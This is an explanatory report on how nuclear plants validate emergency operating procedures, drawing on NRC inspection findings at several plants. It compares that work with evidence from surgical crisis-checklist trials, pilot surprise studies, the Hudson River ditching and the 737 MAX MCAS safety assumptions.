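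The workshop did not settle how much testing is enough. Its report concludes that existing guidance calls for multiple crews and a range of conditions but gives little help in deciding how many of each. The organisers also warn that they did not have the participants' recommendations peer reviewed or seek consensus on them, so a plant can't cite them as an agreed standard.

### Checking predictions against crews

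If a safety case relies on expert judgement about what operators will do, it would help to know how accurate such judgements are. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a formal way of making them, in which analysts study an action and estimate the probability that a crew will fail at it. A plant's probabilistic risk assessment then uses these estimates.

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared such predictions with what fourteen licensed crews did in simulated accidents at the Halden project's research simulator. Thirteen teams of analysts made the predictions without knowing the results. The study evaluated nine actions in ruptures of a steam generator tube and four in losses of feedwater. According to *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (2018), each team predicted a failure probability, the conditions that would most affect performance, and how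 events would unfold in the control room. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) later made the same kind of comparison on an American plant's simulator.

Fourteen crews is a large number for this field. A test of that size can show that a predicted failure rate is far too low, but it can't confirm a very low rate, as one would expect from Fuld's argument. Suppose a team predicts that one crew in 1,000 will fail, and three of the 14 do. The prediction is almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, a result that bad would have less than a one-in-a-million chance. If all 14 succeed, the result is consistent with the prediction, but also with a much higher failure rate. If the true rate were 10 per cent, all 14 crews would still succeed 23 per cent of the time.

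The predictions about *how* crews would struggle are easier to check. If analysts expect operators to lose time over a particular reading, the recordings will show whether they did, and a few crews may be enough to prove the analysts wrong. These predictions are also more useful to someone revising an EOP, because they identify something to change.

The researchers recommended improving both HRA methods and the way analysts apply them, so a plant should be wary of treating one team's estimate as independent proof that its procedures work. The NRC also limited the international study to methods for accidents that begin inside the plant while the reactor is at full power, which leaves out fires, floods and shutdown conditions.

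### Larger collections of simulator data

Plants do far more simulator runs in training than they ever will in validation. Since 2012, one American nuclear station has used a system called SACADA to record its crews' performance in routine training. Instructors and crews enter the data using a short list of standard categories, so that busy training staff can keep recording for years.

Six crews that each complete ten recorded exercises a year produce 60 runs, one more than the 59 in the table. As with the Korean runs, though, these come from only six crews. The exercises are also meant for training. Boring and Lau note that scenarios for teaching operators usually differ from scenarios for testing a system, and an instructor may step in to help where a tester would stay silent. The records show how crews performed with the existing procedures, so they can't directly validate a new one. Using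 another station's results is risky because plants and simulators differ.

Analysts can still use a database to answer some questions that they can't answer from a small validation. At the workshop, Nathan Lau proposed a databank of training data for studying how much crew measurements vary. With enough records, analysts could estimate ρ, the similarity between runs by the same crew, which would give a plant some idea of how much evidence its 21 runs provide. The records could also show whether the crews in a validation were typical of the plant's operators or unusually good.

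Nobody seems to have checked validation results against later experience. The Nuclear Energy Agency's report mentions licensing examinations, emergency drills and plant operation as sources of data, but workshop participants knew of no case where anyone had compared these data with the conclusions of a validation. Such a comparison would be useful because it could show whether procedures that passed easily on the simulator kept causing trouble in drills.

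### What a validation report may claim

At the hypothetical plant, all three crews succeeded in seven scenarios each. Its report can state that these crews, with their present training, kept the simulated plant within its safety limits in these seven accidents. It can also list the defects that the test uncovered and the writers corrected, and identify which corrections a crew has since tried. If the slowest crew finished a critical action with 15 minutes to spare, the report should give that number, because it is more informative than the word "passed".

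The report should not claim that operators will succeed in 95 per cent of accidents, or that 21 successes out of 21 prove the procedures reliable. If it makes any claim about a failure rate, it should give the number of crews as well as the number of runs, and explain how it accounted for each crew running seven scenarios.

A plant can reasonably conclude that its procedures are acceptable for use if it makes clear that this is a judgement. The report should list what the judgement rests on besides the simulator runs, and state which items share the same crew, computer model or early draft. A reviewer who doubts one item can then set it aside and judge whether the rest is enough.

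## When the validation file is complete and the procedure still fails

Reviewing only a plant's paperwork shows little more than whether the paperwork is in order. After Three Mile Island, each American plant committed to a set programme for writing, checking and teaching its new EOPs, and the NRC spent several years auditing whether plants followed it. *Task HF4*, the NRC's history of its work on procedures, dates the first audits to 1984. In August 1986 the agency warned the industry that many plants did not seem to be developing their procedures properly. In early 1988 the staff suspended the compliance checks and began inspecting whether the procedures themselves were accurate and usable.

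The NRC (1988) explained the new approach in its report on Crystal River 3, a plant in Florida. The agency had taken a long time to approve many plants' programmes for producing EOPs, and the plants had put their procedures into use anyway. Inspectors therefore examined the finished EOPs directly. They judged a set adequate if operators could understand it and perform it successfully, and if it contained the accident strategy of the plant's owners' group. Some plants had departed far from their programmes when producing the procedures, but the inspectors treated this as secondary.

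The inspections covered 28 plants. In April 1989 the NRC published the lessons from the March to October 1988 inspections as NUREG-1358. The report raised concerns about how the industry developed its EOPs and restated the essentials of NUREG-0899, which was almost seven years old. A third round of inspections ran until September 1991, and a supplement to NUREG-1358 followed a year later. The NRC (1992) summarised the supplement in a notice to all plants. Some plants had fixed the earlier problems, but inspectors still found technical concerns in most of the third-round inspections.

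The notice lists six weaknesses in the plants' programmes: inadequate verification and validation, poor records of departures from the approved guidelines, weak or neglected writer's guides, inadequate training or rules for using the EOPs, loose control of revisions, and too little money and staff. It also lists eight kinds of error that resulted. Some steps required instruments the plant didn't have, or equipment that nobody could reach. Others called for actions that accident conditions would make impossible. The notice has no counts, so it doesn't show which errors were common. It links defects in EOPs to operators' poor performance in requalification examinations.

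### Signed forms at Robinson

H. B. Robinson Unit 2 is a pressurized water reactor in South Carolina. A five-person NRC team inspected its EOPs in March 1994, after an earlier team found weaknesses there in 1989 (NRC, 1994).

The plant kept a history file for each procedure. The files the team sampled contained completed change forms, signed by the people who had reviewed each revision, and various records of validation exercises. They didn't include which scenarios crews had run on the simulator, how many they had run, or how the crews were made up. The team also found no record of the discrepancies reviewers had identified and resolved, the results of walk-throughs, or the user comments that had led to changes. The plant's rules didn't require these records.

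Nobody could tell from the file whether a crew had run several hard accidents and corrected every fault it met. Missing records don't prove that the tests were bad, but the inspectors soon found faults that a careful walk-through should have caught.

In the procedure for a flooded containment, step 2 reads "Sample CV Sump Water for Activity", which means testing the water at the bottom of the containment for radioactivity. A chemistry specialist told the team that this was impossible because chemists could take such a sample only from the residual heat removal system. The plant had never required its chemistry department to review the procedure. A control room operator would have had little reason to notice the problem, because operators carry out the step by making a telephone call.

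Another procedure referred operators to a panel labelled "DG", but the equipment was on panel "GC" and the team could not find a panel "DG". Most of the other mismatches between labels and procedures were minor, but there were so many that the team doubted how well the plant had validated steps outside the control room.

A less visible fault could have done more harm. If a plant loses all alternating-current power, a steam-driven pump can still supply water to the steam generators. The Robinson procedure called for the crew to switch this pump to another water supply when its tank had fallen to 10 per cent. The plant's own study of such a power loss required the switch at 34 per cent to keep the pump operable, so a crew that followed the procedure exactly could have lost the pump.

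### The validation that inspectors watched

The team also watched the plant validate a revision of EPP-9 on the simulator and in a tabletop review. Crews use this procedure when the tank that feeds the emergency pumps is running low. They must switch the pumps to the water that has collected in the containment, and they have little time to do it.

The revision had changed some of the steps in the "response not obtained" column, but the crew performed none of the steps in that column because everything worked during the run. The plant could easily have tested them by having the instructor simulate the failure of a valve or two.

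The plant didn't use a full crew either, so the exercise could not show whether there were enough people. Step 12 requires four actions in different places but has the crew send only one operator. The three auxiliary operators usually on shift, who work the equipment outside the control room, might all still have been busy with step 10.

Timing also caused problems. Certain actions were due once the tank fell below 9 per cent, but the level reached 6.87 per cent before the crew took them. The operator was reading a small mechanical gauge, although a computer display also showed the level. At step 24 the tank was still at 11 per cent, and the crew had to go back round a loop in the procedure, which raised the question of whether they should start another pump. The IAEA's desk checklist includes a check for this kind of loop.

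The plant's validators missed all of this. They also missed that the senior operator was paraphrasing about half the steps instead of reading them out, which adds mental work and a chance of error. Some entries on the inspectors' long list concern only format, such as a caution that the writers had numbered as a step. But the inspectors had watched the same exercise as the validators, who could have seen the serious faults too.

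The plant had done well to give the validation team an auxiliary operator, who could comment on the work outside the control room. Staff told the inspectors that this was unusual.

### Crews that left the procedure

The NRC team wrote two scenarios for its own simulator test and used the smallest crew the plant's licence allowed. Two auxiliary operators simulated their part in the actual plant.

In the first scenario, a steam generator tube ruptured and a main steam line broke. The crew closed all the main steam isolation valves before reaching the diagnostic part of the EOPs. This cut the steam generators off from the turbine, removed the main path for taking heat out of the reactor, and could have led to an uncontrolled and unmonitored release through the relief valves. The team judged that the approved strategy would not have required closing every isolation valve.

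In the second scenario, the plant lost all alternating-current power. The crew let the emergency diesel generators run for a long time without adequate cooling, even though two temperature alarms were lit for one of them. If the crew had followed the procedure, they would have shut that generator down sooner.

Two runs can't show how often crews would depart from the EOPs. But the plant's user guide called the EOPs a "tool" and allowed crews to perform steps out of order, and crews learned the same thing in training. The departures were therefore accepted practice, not one crew's lapse.

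The plant's position has some merit, because procedures can be wrong, as several of Robinson's were, and a skilled crew may sometimes see a better response. But if crews may rearrange the steps, a test of the written order is weak evidence of what they will do in an accident. The inspectors also worried that a crew could put the plant into a state that none of its EOPs covered. A plant that wants to give crews this freedom should test them while they are using it.

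### The overall verdict

After all this, the inspectors concluded that Robinson's EOPs and their supporting procedures were "generally adequate". They had good reasons. The EOPs mostly followed Westinghouse's recommended accident strategy and sequence of actions, and their entry conditions and transitions stayed close to its guidelines. The large flowcharts helped operators diagnose the plant's condition quickly and keep an overall picture of events much better than the text procedures did. In an area where the plant had recently improved its labels, the team found very few mismatches and no major ones.

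The team also cited four violations: a lack of audits by the plant's quality assurance staff, errors in procedures and drawings, incomplete copies of procedures, and failure to correct known problems. It said the verification and validation programme did not give adequate assurance that operators could perform the EOPs as written.

These findings are compatible, because a procedure can have a sound strategy and still contain a wrong label, which an experienced operator will often work around. None of the failures happened in a real accident. But the plant's file could not have supported the inspectors' favourable verdict, which they reached by reviewing the procedures, walking through them and running a crew themselves. The verdict also applies to the set as a whole, so it provides little assurance about individual errors, such as the one involving the tank that should have read 34 per cent.

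### Nine Mile Point in 1988

The 1986 plan for Nine Mile Point Unit 1 had 25 scripted scenarios and was far more specific than anything in Robinson's files. Yet by 1988 the plant's EOPs were on a list of problems to solve before the reactor could restart.

Niagara Mohawk's *Nine Mile Point Unit 1 Restart Action Plan* (1989) gives the owner's account. The company shut the unit down in December 1987 because of vibration in the feedwater system, and kept it shut as it found other problems, including gaps in its inspection programme and faulty fire barriers. In July 1988 the NRC set out what the company had to do before restarting. It cited inspection report 50-220/88-22, on the operators' knowledge and use of the EOPs, among the problems that managers had failed to recognise and remedy.

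The company ordered a study of why operators had been unable to carry out the EOPs despite their training, and why operations managers hadn't known. It also committed to checking that the values in the EOPs matched current design information, and to adding controls to keep the procedures up to date. The unit was out of service for a long time, and the inspection described in the NRC's *Nine Mile Point Unit 1 Readiness Assessment Team Inspection* (1990) did not take place until April and May 1990. The EOPs were only one of many reasons for the delay.

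It is unclear whether the plant ever ran the 25 scenarios, so the 1988 findings can't be used to judge them. If it didn't run them, the case shows only that a good plan doesn't help unless it is carried out. If it did, the plan included only one shift, and that shift's success would have been little evidence about the others. The operators may also have coped in 1986 and lost the skill later. A dated list of runs and crews would resolve most of this uncertainty, but the same records were missing at Robinson.

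### The wrong people in the trial

At Robinson the chemists had no part in the review. Crystal River's programme included the right methods, namely table-top reviews, control room walk-throughs, and scenarios on a Babcock & Wilcox simulator. But it relied too heavily on one person, who wrote most of the procedures and also carried out most of the walk-throughs.

The NRC team found many mismatches between the procedures and the equipment labels, along with small errors in the order of steps. It blamed the author's familiarity with the procedures, which makes such errors hard to see. It asked the plant to repeat the reviews and walk-throughs with other people, and suggested that they need not be licensed operators, who might also miss the problems because of their expertise.

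Reviewers who know the writer's guide and the general design of the plant are good at finding different problems than operators are, so using them is compatible with the rule that a procedure's intended users should validate it. These reviewers will compare every word with every label, while an operator will read "pump B" and reach for the right switch even if the label is different. That habit is useful in an emergency, but it means that a successful run by operators doesn't prove the text is right.

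Crystal River's operators were confident that their EOPs would work. The inspectors agreed that the procedures were adequate, and saw no operator confused by a mismatched label. In interviews, the operators also considered their methods for keeping their place good enough for using several procedures at once, but they had difficulty doing this in the walk-throughs. They marked their place with loose sheets of paper or their fingers, and said that they would take the unstapled procedures out of their binders and lay them on a desk, where pages could easily get mixed up. Almost everyone also thought that "ensure" and "verify" meant the same thing, although the writer's guide said they did not. A questionnaire after a simulator run would have recorded the operators' confidence but not the risk of mixing up loose pages.

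### Corrections and steps that nobody tried

The NRC (1988) also inspected Cooper, a boiling water reactor in Nebraska, that summer. It found the plant's validation programme generally acceptable and its handling of discrepancies mostly satisfactory. The team objected to how the plant had closed discrepancies 3 and 84, because it had closed both by promising to act later. If the plant numbered its discrepancies in order, there were at least 84, so these two were a small share.

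Discrepancy 3 concerned boron, which operators can add to the reactor by an alternative route if the normal system fails. They were to stop after adding 275 pounds each of boric acid and borax, but had no way to determine the weights. In 1984 the plant said it would develop a procedure for this, but four years later it still had none. The recommendation for Discrepancy 84 was to store jumpers, the short wires that operators use to bypass an automatic safeguard, ready for use. The plant said it would do this for all jumpers, but for one step of the EOPs there were no jumpers in place and no instructions on where to connect them. The step instead referred operators to 13 pages of electrical drawings.

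Anyone reading the file would have seen two closed items. Asking an operator to fetch the jumpers would have revealed the problem in minutes.

A step can also be possible but too slow. The NRC (1990) found an example at McGuire, a two-unit plant in North Carolina. After a loss of all alternating-current power, someone has to restore cooling water to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. Engineers had evaluated the seals for up to 10 minutes without cooling and expected minimal damage in that time. When the inspectors walked through the step, they found that restoring the water would take about 20 minutes. The operator in the walk-through also mimed actions that would have disabled the other unit, which was supposed to be running, because the instructions for the two units weren't clearly separated.

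Apart from several discrepancies, McGuire's guidelines for verification and validation met the objectives of NUREG-0899. The plant offered to shorten the work or to analyze whether the seals could last longer.

Validation often seems less thorough for work done away from the main control panels. At Nine Mile Point Unit 2, a separate and newer reactor, the NRC's *Nine Mile Point 2 Emergency Operating Procedure Inspection* (1991) concluded that the EOPs were technically correct and that the staff could carry them out, and it praised the operators' understanding of them. Most of the faults were in the supporting procedures, which the plant had validated less well. The jumpers were in place, each cut to fit a particular pair of terminals, but neither the tags nor the instructions showed which jumper went with which terminals. An operator could use the long ones first and be left with jumpers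 too short to reach the remaining terminals.

### Numbers that go out of date

A procedure that was correct when a crew tested it can be wrong a few years later, even if its text hasn't changed. Many steps depend on setpoints, the values at which a crew must act or an alarm must sound. The setpoints depend on instruments, calculations and equipment that other departments maintain.

At Cooper, one EOP applied when temperatures rose too high in any of about 30 rooms and areas outside the primary containment. Eight of the alarms were supposed to sound at 160°F, but their settings had drifted to between 145 and 148°F. An alarm therefore no longer showed that an area had reached the temperature on which the procedure was based, although an early warning is better than a late one. The plant had not been calibrating these instruments regularly. Its staff had noticed the drift themselves and corrected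 it during the inspection.

At Robinson, a contractor had calculated the setpoints from information that the plant supplied in about 1990, and the plant put them into the EOPs without checking them. In March 1993 an independent reviewer at the plant found several errors in the pressurizer level setpoint, wrong data in what the plant had sent the contractor, and arithmetic mistakes for the subcooling monitor, whose reading is meant to stop a crew from repeating the mistake at Three Mile Island.

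The reviewer's organisation recorded these problems as comments, a category that required no correction. Managers agreed to review all the calculations, then cut the budget and postponed the deadline. Under the plant's rules, staff had to delete any comment after a year unless someone upgraded it to a finding. When the NRC arrived in March 1994, the errors were still in the setpoints. The comments had been deleted from the computer records, so it would have been hard to tell from the file that the work was unfinished.

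The same team found that 20 power supplies in the reactor protection system were a different type from those on the drawings and were rated at 40 volts instead of 45. The error had apparently been there for more than 25 years. Some of them fed pressurizer level instruments, and so affected the calculations behind the EOPs.

Periodic review doesn't necessarily catch such changes, because a reader who has only the procedure can't see them. Crystal River reviewed its procedures every two years, but on paper, without a walk-through or a simulator run. Cooper had changed how it would add boron, so the quantities in pounds no longer fitted the method.

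Staff can also add an untested instruction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Special Inspections* describes a plant where operators manually shut down the reactor when a pool of water reached 95°F, following an instruction on a control room card. The plant's rules required a review of the card, but nobody had done one, and the card contradicted procedures that had been reviewed. An auditor who checked only the EOPs would have missed the card.

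### Conditions outside the tested range

Some steps work in a walk-through because the plant is intact when people try them. At Crystal River, one procedure required an operator to close a locked breaker in the auxiliary building so that the crew could open a valve for long-term cooling. The inspectors assumed that the core had already suffered massive damage. Highly radioactive coolant might then be flowing through pipes in that building, making it unsafe to enter. The simple remedy was to close the breaker earlier, before the crew starts to recirculate the contaminated water. The team found only one fault of this type, by asking what the building would be like at that point in the accident.

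Cooper's radiation analysis contradicted its EOPs. After Three Mile Island, the plant's engineers calculated that radiation would keep people out of the reactor building after an accident, and they assured the NRC that nobody would need to go in. The NRC accepted this in 1983. The plant's later EOPs sent people into the building for several tasks, including some essential to controlling the accident. Each document could pass a review on its own, and nobody seems to have compared the two.

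A plant may also leave an accident out because it looks too unlikely. McGuire's EOPs did not cover uncontrolled steam loss from all four steam generators at once, and the plant justified the omission with a probability calculation. During the 1990 inspection, its staff recognised that the calculation had treated failures of the steam isolation valves as independent. A single cause could disable several valves together, so the accident was more likely than they had thought. The plant then began to reconsider the procedures. Running the existing procedures on a simulator would not have revealed this gap, because none of them covered the accident.

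The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, on 11 March 2011, went much further beyond what crews had practised. A tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out most of its electrical power, including, at some reactors, the batteries that supplied the control room instruments. Crews can't follow symptom-based procedures if they can't read the instruments, and a validation in which every gauge has power provides no evidence about that situation.

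Plants also have severe accident guidelines, which are instructions for protecting the public after the core is damaged. After Fukushima, the NRC inspected these guidelines at all 104 operating American reactors. In a statement reprinted by ENEWSPF (2011), it said that it believed the plants were safe overall, but that many needed to do more to train their staff or keep the guidelines up to date.

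The untested condition can also be fairly ordinary. In April 2013, Nine Mile Point Unit 1 lost all shutdown cooling during a refuelling outage, when the water was less than two hours from boiling. The NRC traced this to inadequate procedures for restoring equipment after an unexpected loss of direct-current control power. The operators restored cooling in time, and there was no actual safety consequence. The event has no known connection with the 1986 scenarios, but a set of tests that almost all start from full power will not cover this kind of event.

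### What to ask for in an audit

Plants can correct these faults. By August 1990 McGuire had dealt adequately with most of the problems inspectors had found the year before. Wolf Creek in Kansas, which the NRC (1994) inspected a few weeks after Robinson, had corrected many earlier weaknesses in its programme and had detailed rules for revising procedures. The EOP inspections described here are more than thirty years old, so they show how validation goes wrong but not how often it does so today. An NRC inspection procedure from 2013 still listed the standards behind them, NUREG-0899 and the 1992 notice, among its references.

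An auditor examining a validation file could ask for the following:

- **A record of every run.** It should give the date, the scenario, the crew's positions and experience, and what the crew did. A signature is no substitute.
- **A marked copy of the procedure.** The marks should show which steps someone has performed, on the simulator or at the equipment, including those in the "response not obtained" column.
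- **The names of the people who did the walk-throughs.** The author should not be the main one, and every department with a step to perform should have taken part.
- **Proof that corrections exist.** For any discrepancy that the plant closed with a promise, the auditor should ask to see the tool, label or new instruction.
- **The source and date of each setpoint.** The plant should also be able to name the person who checks the EOPs when an instrument or a calculation changes.
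- **Measured times beside the deadlines.** If the plant has extended a deadline, the file should contain the analysis that justifies it.
- **The conditions assumed for work outside the control room.** These include radiation, heat, lighting, radio reception and the number of people free to go.
- **The plant's rules for departing from the EOPs.** If crews may change the order of steps, some of the tests should show what happens when they do.
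- **A list of what nobody has tested.** It should cover accidents, starting conditions and failed instruments, with a reason for each omission.

An auditor who has only an afternoon should spend most of it away from the validation file. For example, the auditor can pick a step done outside the control room, give the procedure to whoever is on shift, and follow that person to the equipment.

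## Evidence from cockpits and operating rooms

The nuclear inspections found faults in particular procedures, but they didn't compare crews who had a procedure with crews who had none. Surgical researchers have made that comparison in a randomised trial. In aviation, researchers have tested pilots on the same emergencies with and without warning. Accident investigators have also found procedures and designs that relied on conditions that weren't present in the accident.

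### A trial with and without checklists

Arriaga and colleagues published the surgical trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, a summary from a US health agency, crises during operations are fairly common in a large hospital but rare for any one clinician, so few people get much practice at handling them. Reactor operators likewise get little practice with real accidents.

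The researchers recruited 17 operating room teams from a teaching hospital and two community hospitals, and ran 106 simulated crises. Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013) lists each team's members as anaesthesia staff, nurses, surgical technologists and someone playing the surgeon. According to NEJM Clinician, the crises included a severe allergic reaction, air in the bloodstream, and heavy bleeding followed by a failing heart rhythm. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with a set of written checklists and the other half from memory.

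Teams missed 23 per cent of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6 per cent when using the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97 per cent of participants said they would want the checklists used if they were the patient.

Runs by the same crew tend to be alike, but this design largely accounts for that by comparing each team with itself. A strong team is strong in both halves of the trial, so the comparison removes much of the difference between teams. Even if the 106 runs count as only 17 pieces of evidence, one per team, luck is a poor explanation for the result. If checklists made no difference and each team was equally likely to do better with or without them, all 17 would do better with checklists in about one in 131,000 trials.

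A plant could use the same design to test a revised EOP, with each crew handling some accidents under the old version and some under the new. Such a comparison would have supported the claim at Krško that new equipment had made operation easier. The crews would first need thorough training on the new version, because they would know the old one much better.

The trial measured completed steps, not patients' survival. It is weak evidence about how a real surgeon would react to a nurse reading instructions aloud in the middle of a haemorrhage, because someone was playing the surgeon. The teams could also expect something to go wrong, because they had come to a simulation centre. In a real operation, somebody has to realise that a routine case has become a crisis and then remember that a checklist exists. The trial compared using a set of checklists with working from memory, so it can't show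 whether any particular checklist is well written.

### Checklists in ordinary workplaces

In other simulations, teams also missed fewer steps when they had a written aid. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a 2023 study protocol, cites one in a simulated intensive care unit, where checklists raised the number of key items performed from 7 to 9. In another, on a simulated surgical ward, teams omitted 33 per cent of critical steps without a written aid and 10 per cent with one.

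*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a 2021 trial in which primary care teams handled simulated emergencies in their own workplaces. The researchers found no significant effect of checklists on the care the teams gave. They point out that the earlier, more encouraging trials used volunteers in simulated surroundings, who may not behave as staff do at work.

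Another possible reason is that the primary care teams lacked some practical skills. Many struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask, and staff used the adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76 per cent of instances. A checklist can remind staff to give adrenaline, but it can't teach them to use the injector. The trials also involved different emergencies and staff, so it is hard to know how much each difference mattered.

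There is much less evidence from real crises. Strong international evidence links the World Health Organization's checklist for routine surgery to fewer deaths and complications. Hospitals perform routine operations every day and can count the results, but crises are rare and unplanned, so researchers have studied crisis checklists mainly in simulators. The 2023 protocol sets out a study of resuscitation teams using an emergency manual with real patients. The fall from 23 to 6 per cent is good evidence that written steps help people in a simulator, but it is not an estimate of lives saved.

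### The same emergency without warning

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, often knowing which ones are coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) examined how well this prepares them for events they don't expect. They gave pilots the same emergencies both in the form familiar from training and unexpectedly. The pilots responded as they had been taught when they knew what was coming, and did worse when they didn't.

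In a test that measures a time margin, a crew that knows which fault to expect needs almost no time for diagnosis, so the evaluator is mostly timing the work that follows. Suppose a crew has 10 minutes to restore cooling after a pump fails. If told about the pump beforehand, the crew finishes in 6 minutes and passes. Without the warning, the same crew using the same procedure spends 5 minutes on a gauge it suspects is faulty, finishes in 11 minutes, and fails.

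Announced tests are still useful. Landman (2018) notes that regulations require standardised scenarios in the checks pilots take to fly a particular type of aircraft, which makes the checks fairly predictable. Standardised scenarios let an examiner hold everyone to the same standard. They also help find bad steps in a procedure, because if a crew can't complete a step even when they know exactly what has failed, surprise can't be the reason. An evaluator could first run an announced test of a new procedure with one crew, correct what goes wrong, and then run the unannounced test with crews who haven't heard about it.

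A crew that has only practised emergencies on schedule may fail an unannounced test because of its training, even if the procedure is sound. In Landman's study, pilots who had trained with unpredictable, varied scenarios handled unexpected situations better than pilots who had not, though the two groups didn't differ significantly in the control tests. Before rewriting a procedure after a poor result, evaluators should find out whether the crew has ever had to recognise the kind of emergency tested without a hint.

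### A checklist for the wrong altitude

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of birds near LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain ditched the Airbus A320 in the Hudson River. All 150 passengers and five crew members got out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2010). Four passengers and a flight attendant were seriously injured.

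The crew had a checklist for the loss of both engines, but it was written for a failure at high altitude, where a crew has time to work through a long list and can dive to gain speed. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), puts the aircraft's highest point at about 3,060 feet. The first officer started the first of the checklist's three parts, but the crew never completed the list. Restarting the engines works best at a certain airspeed, and both pilots realised that they were below it and too low to reach it in a dive.

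The pilots also could not learn from the engines' sensors whether a restart was worth trying. The NTSB noted that sensors in modern engines could detect a problem, but that no commercially available engine could identify the type of damage and recommend a response.

Before asking for the checklist, the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity. The NTSB found that this improved the outcome, because it kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which includes protection against a stall. An evaluator comparing his actions with a script could easily have marked the early start as a deviation. The crew at Robinson also acted out of order, but that made matters worse. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to look at what each action did to the aircraft or the plant.

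Everyone survived, but that doesn't show that the checklist worked. Its entry condition, the loss of both engines, was reasonable, and the crew met it. However, finishing the checklist also required enough altitude, which was an unstated condition. A simulator test that began at cruising altitude could have gone perfectly, while one that began at 3,000 feet would have shown within a few minutes that nobody could finish. The NRC's fire guidance already requires analysts to look for the worst moment for a failure when an action has a deadline, and doing the same would help anyone choosing where to start a simulator run.

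NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010) calls for a separate checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, and for validated guidelines on designing emergency checklists. The guidelines would cover length, the position of critical items such as starting the auxiliary power unit, and "opt outs or gates", which let a crew leave a section that doesn't apply. A gate could simply be an altitude below which the crew skips the restart and prepares to land. It would need its own test, with simulator runs that start just above and just below that altitude.

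### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single sensor could trigger it, and on each accident flight one gave a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down for about 10 seconds. The pilots could correct this with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS acted again 5 seconds later.

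NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the danger of unwanted commands to the stabiliser. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise such a command and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and would follow their memorised procedures. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves when it should not, includes turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches and then trimming by hand. The passage of FAA guidance that the NTSB quotes uses the word "immediate" but gives no number of seconds.

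Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that the pilots would respond in time. The rating determined the safety requirements for the equipment, procedures and training, so an optimistic assumption about the crew could lower the standard that the hardware had to meet.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose going down. But Boeing didn't simulate the sensor fault that caused the movement in the real flights. That fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also had a general caution alert.

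Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to see how pilots responded to stabiliser movement, whatever the cause. One test can stand in for many faults, an idea similar to the one behind symptom-based procedures, but only if those faults all look alike to the pilots. Here, the fault that moved the stabiliser also produced other symptoms, each of which could send the crew to a different checklist.

Recorded data from three flights show how the crews responded. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same problem. They countered several nose-down commands before the captain used the cutout switches. He turned the electric trim back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he switched the trim off again and left it off. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

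The Lion Air accident crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in 6 minutes, but the last few corrections fell short. The Ethiopian captain began correcting about 3 seconds after the first MCAS movement stopped. His crew then used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The data are consistent with the switches no longer being in the cutout position shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

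None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed. But all three acted, and the Ethiopian captain's first correction was quick. Recognising that the repeated movements called for the runaway stabiliser procedure took longer. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* nose-down command, and the stopping and starting may have made the failure harder to identify. A test that timed only the first correction would have missed this delay. Starting some simulator runs after the situation has already worsened would also help show whether the correct step still works by then.

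After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered the flight manual revised to describe the symptoms of a false sensor reading and to instruct pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. These clearer instructions were not enough to prevent the Ethiopian accident four months later.

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. Where safety assessments assumed that pilots would react immediately and correctly to a failure, it wanted Boeing and other makers of large aircraft to consider how all the alerts that could accompany the failure would affect pilots' recognition and response. It asked the FAA to develop sound methods for validating such assumptions and build them into its rules. It also wanted aircraft to show pilots which action should come first when several alerts occur together. The FAA and industry had recognised in a joint study in 2002 that the methods for checking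 human responses needed improvement.

### What regulators have changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. According to the FAA's summary (2021), section 119(b) bars the agency from approving a new or amended aircraft type unless the manufacturer has accounted for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The FAA also funded *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a research review by Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022).

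The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) replaced 1988 guidance on safety assessments. If an assessment relies on pilots to act, the manufacturer should now verify that the aircraft gives the necessary indications, that pilots will recognise them, and that pilots can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. Where pilots might not respond as expected, the manufacturer should work out the consequences and decide which tasks or systems to change. If it can't validate an important assumption, it should build in extra caution or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is somewhat wrong.

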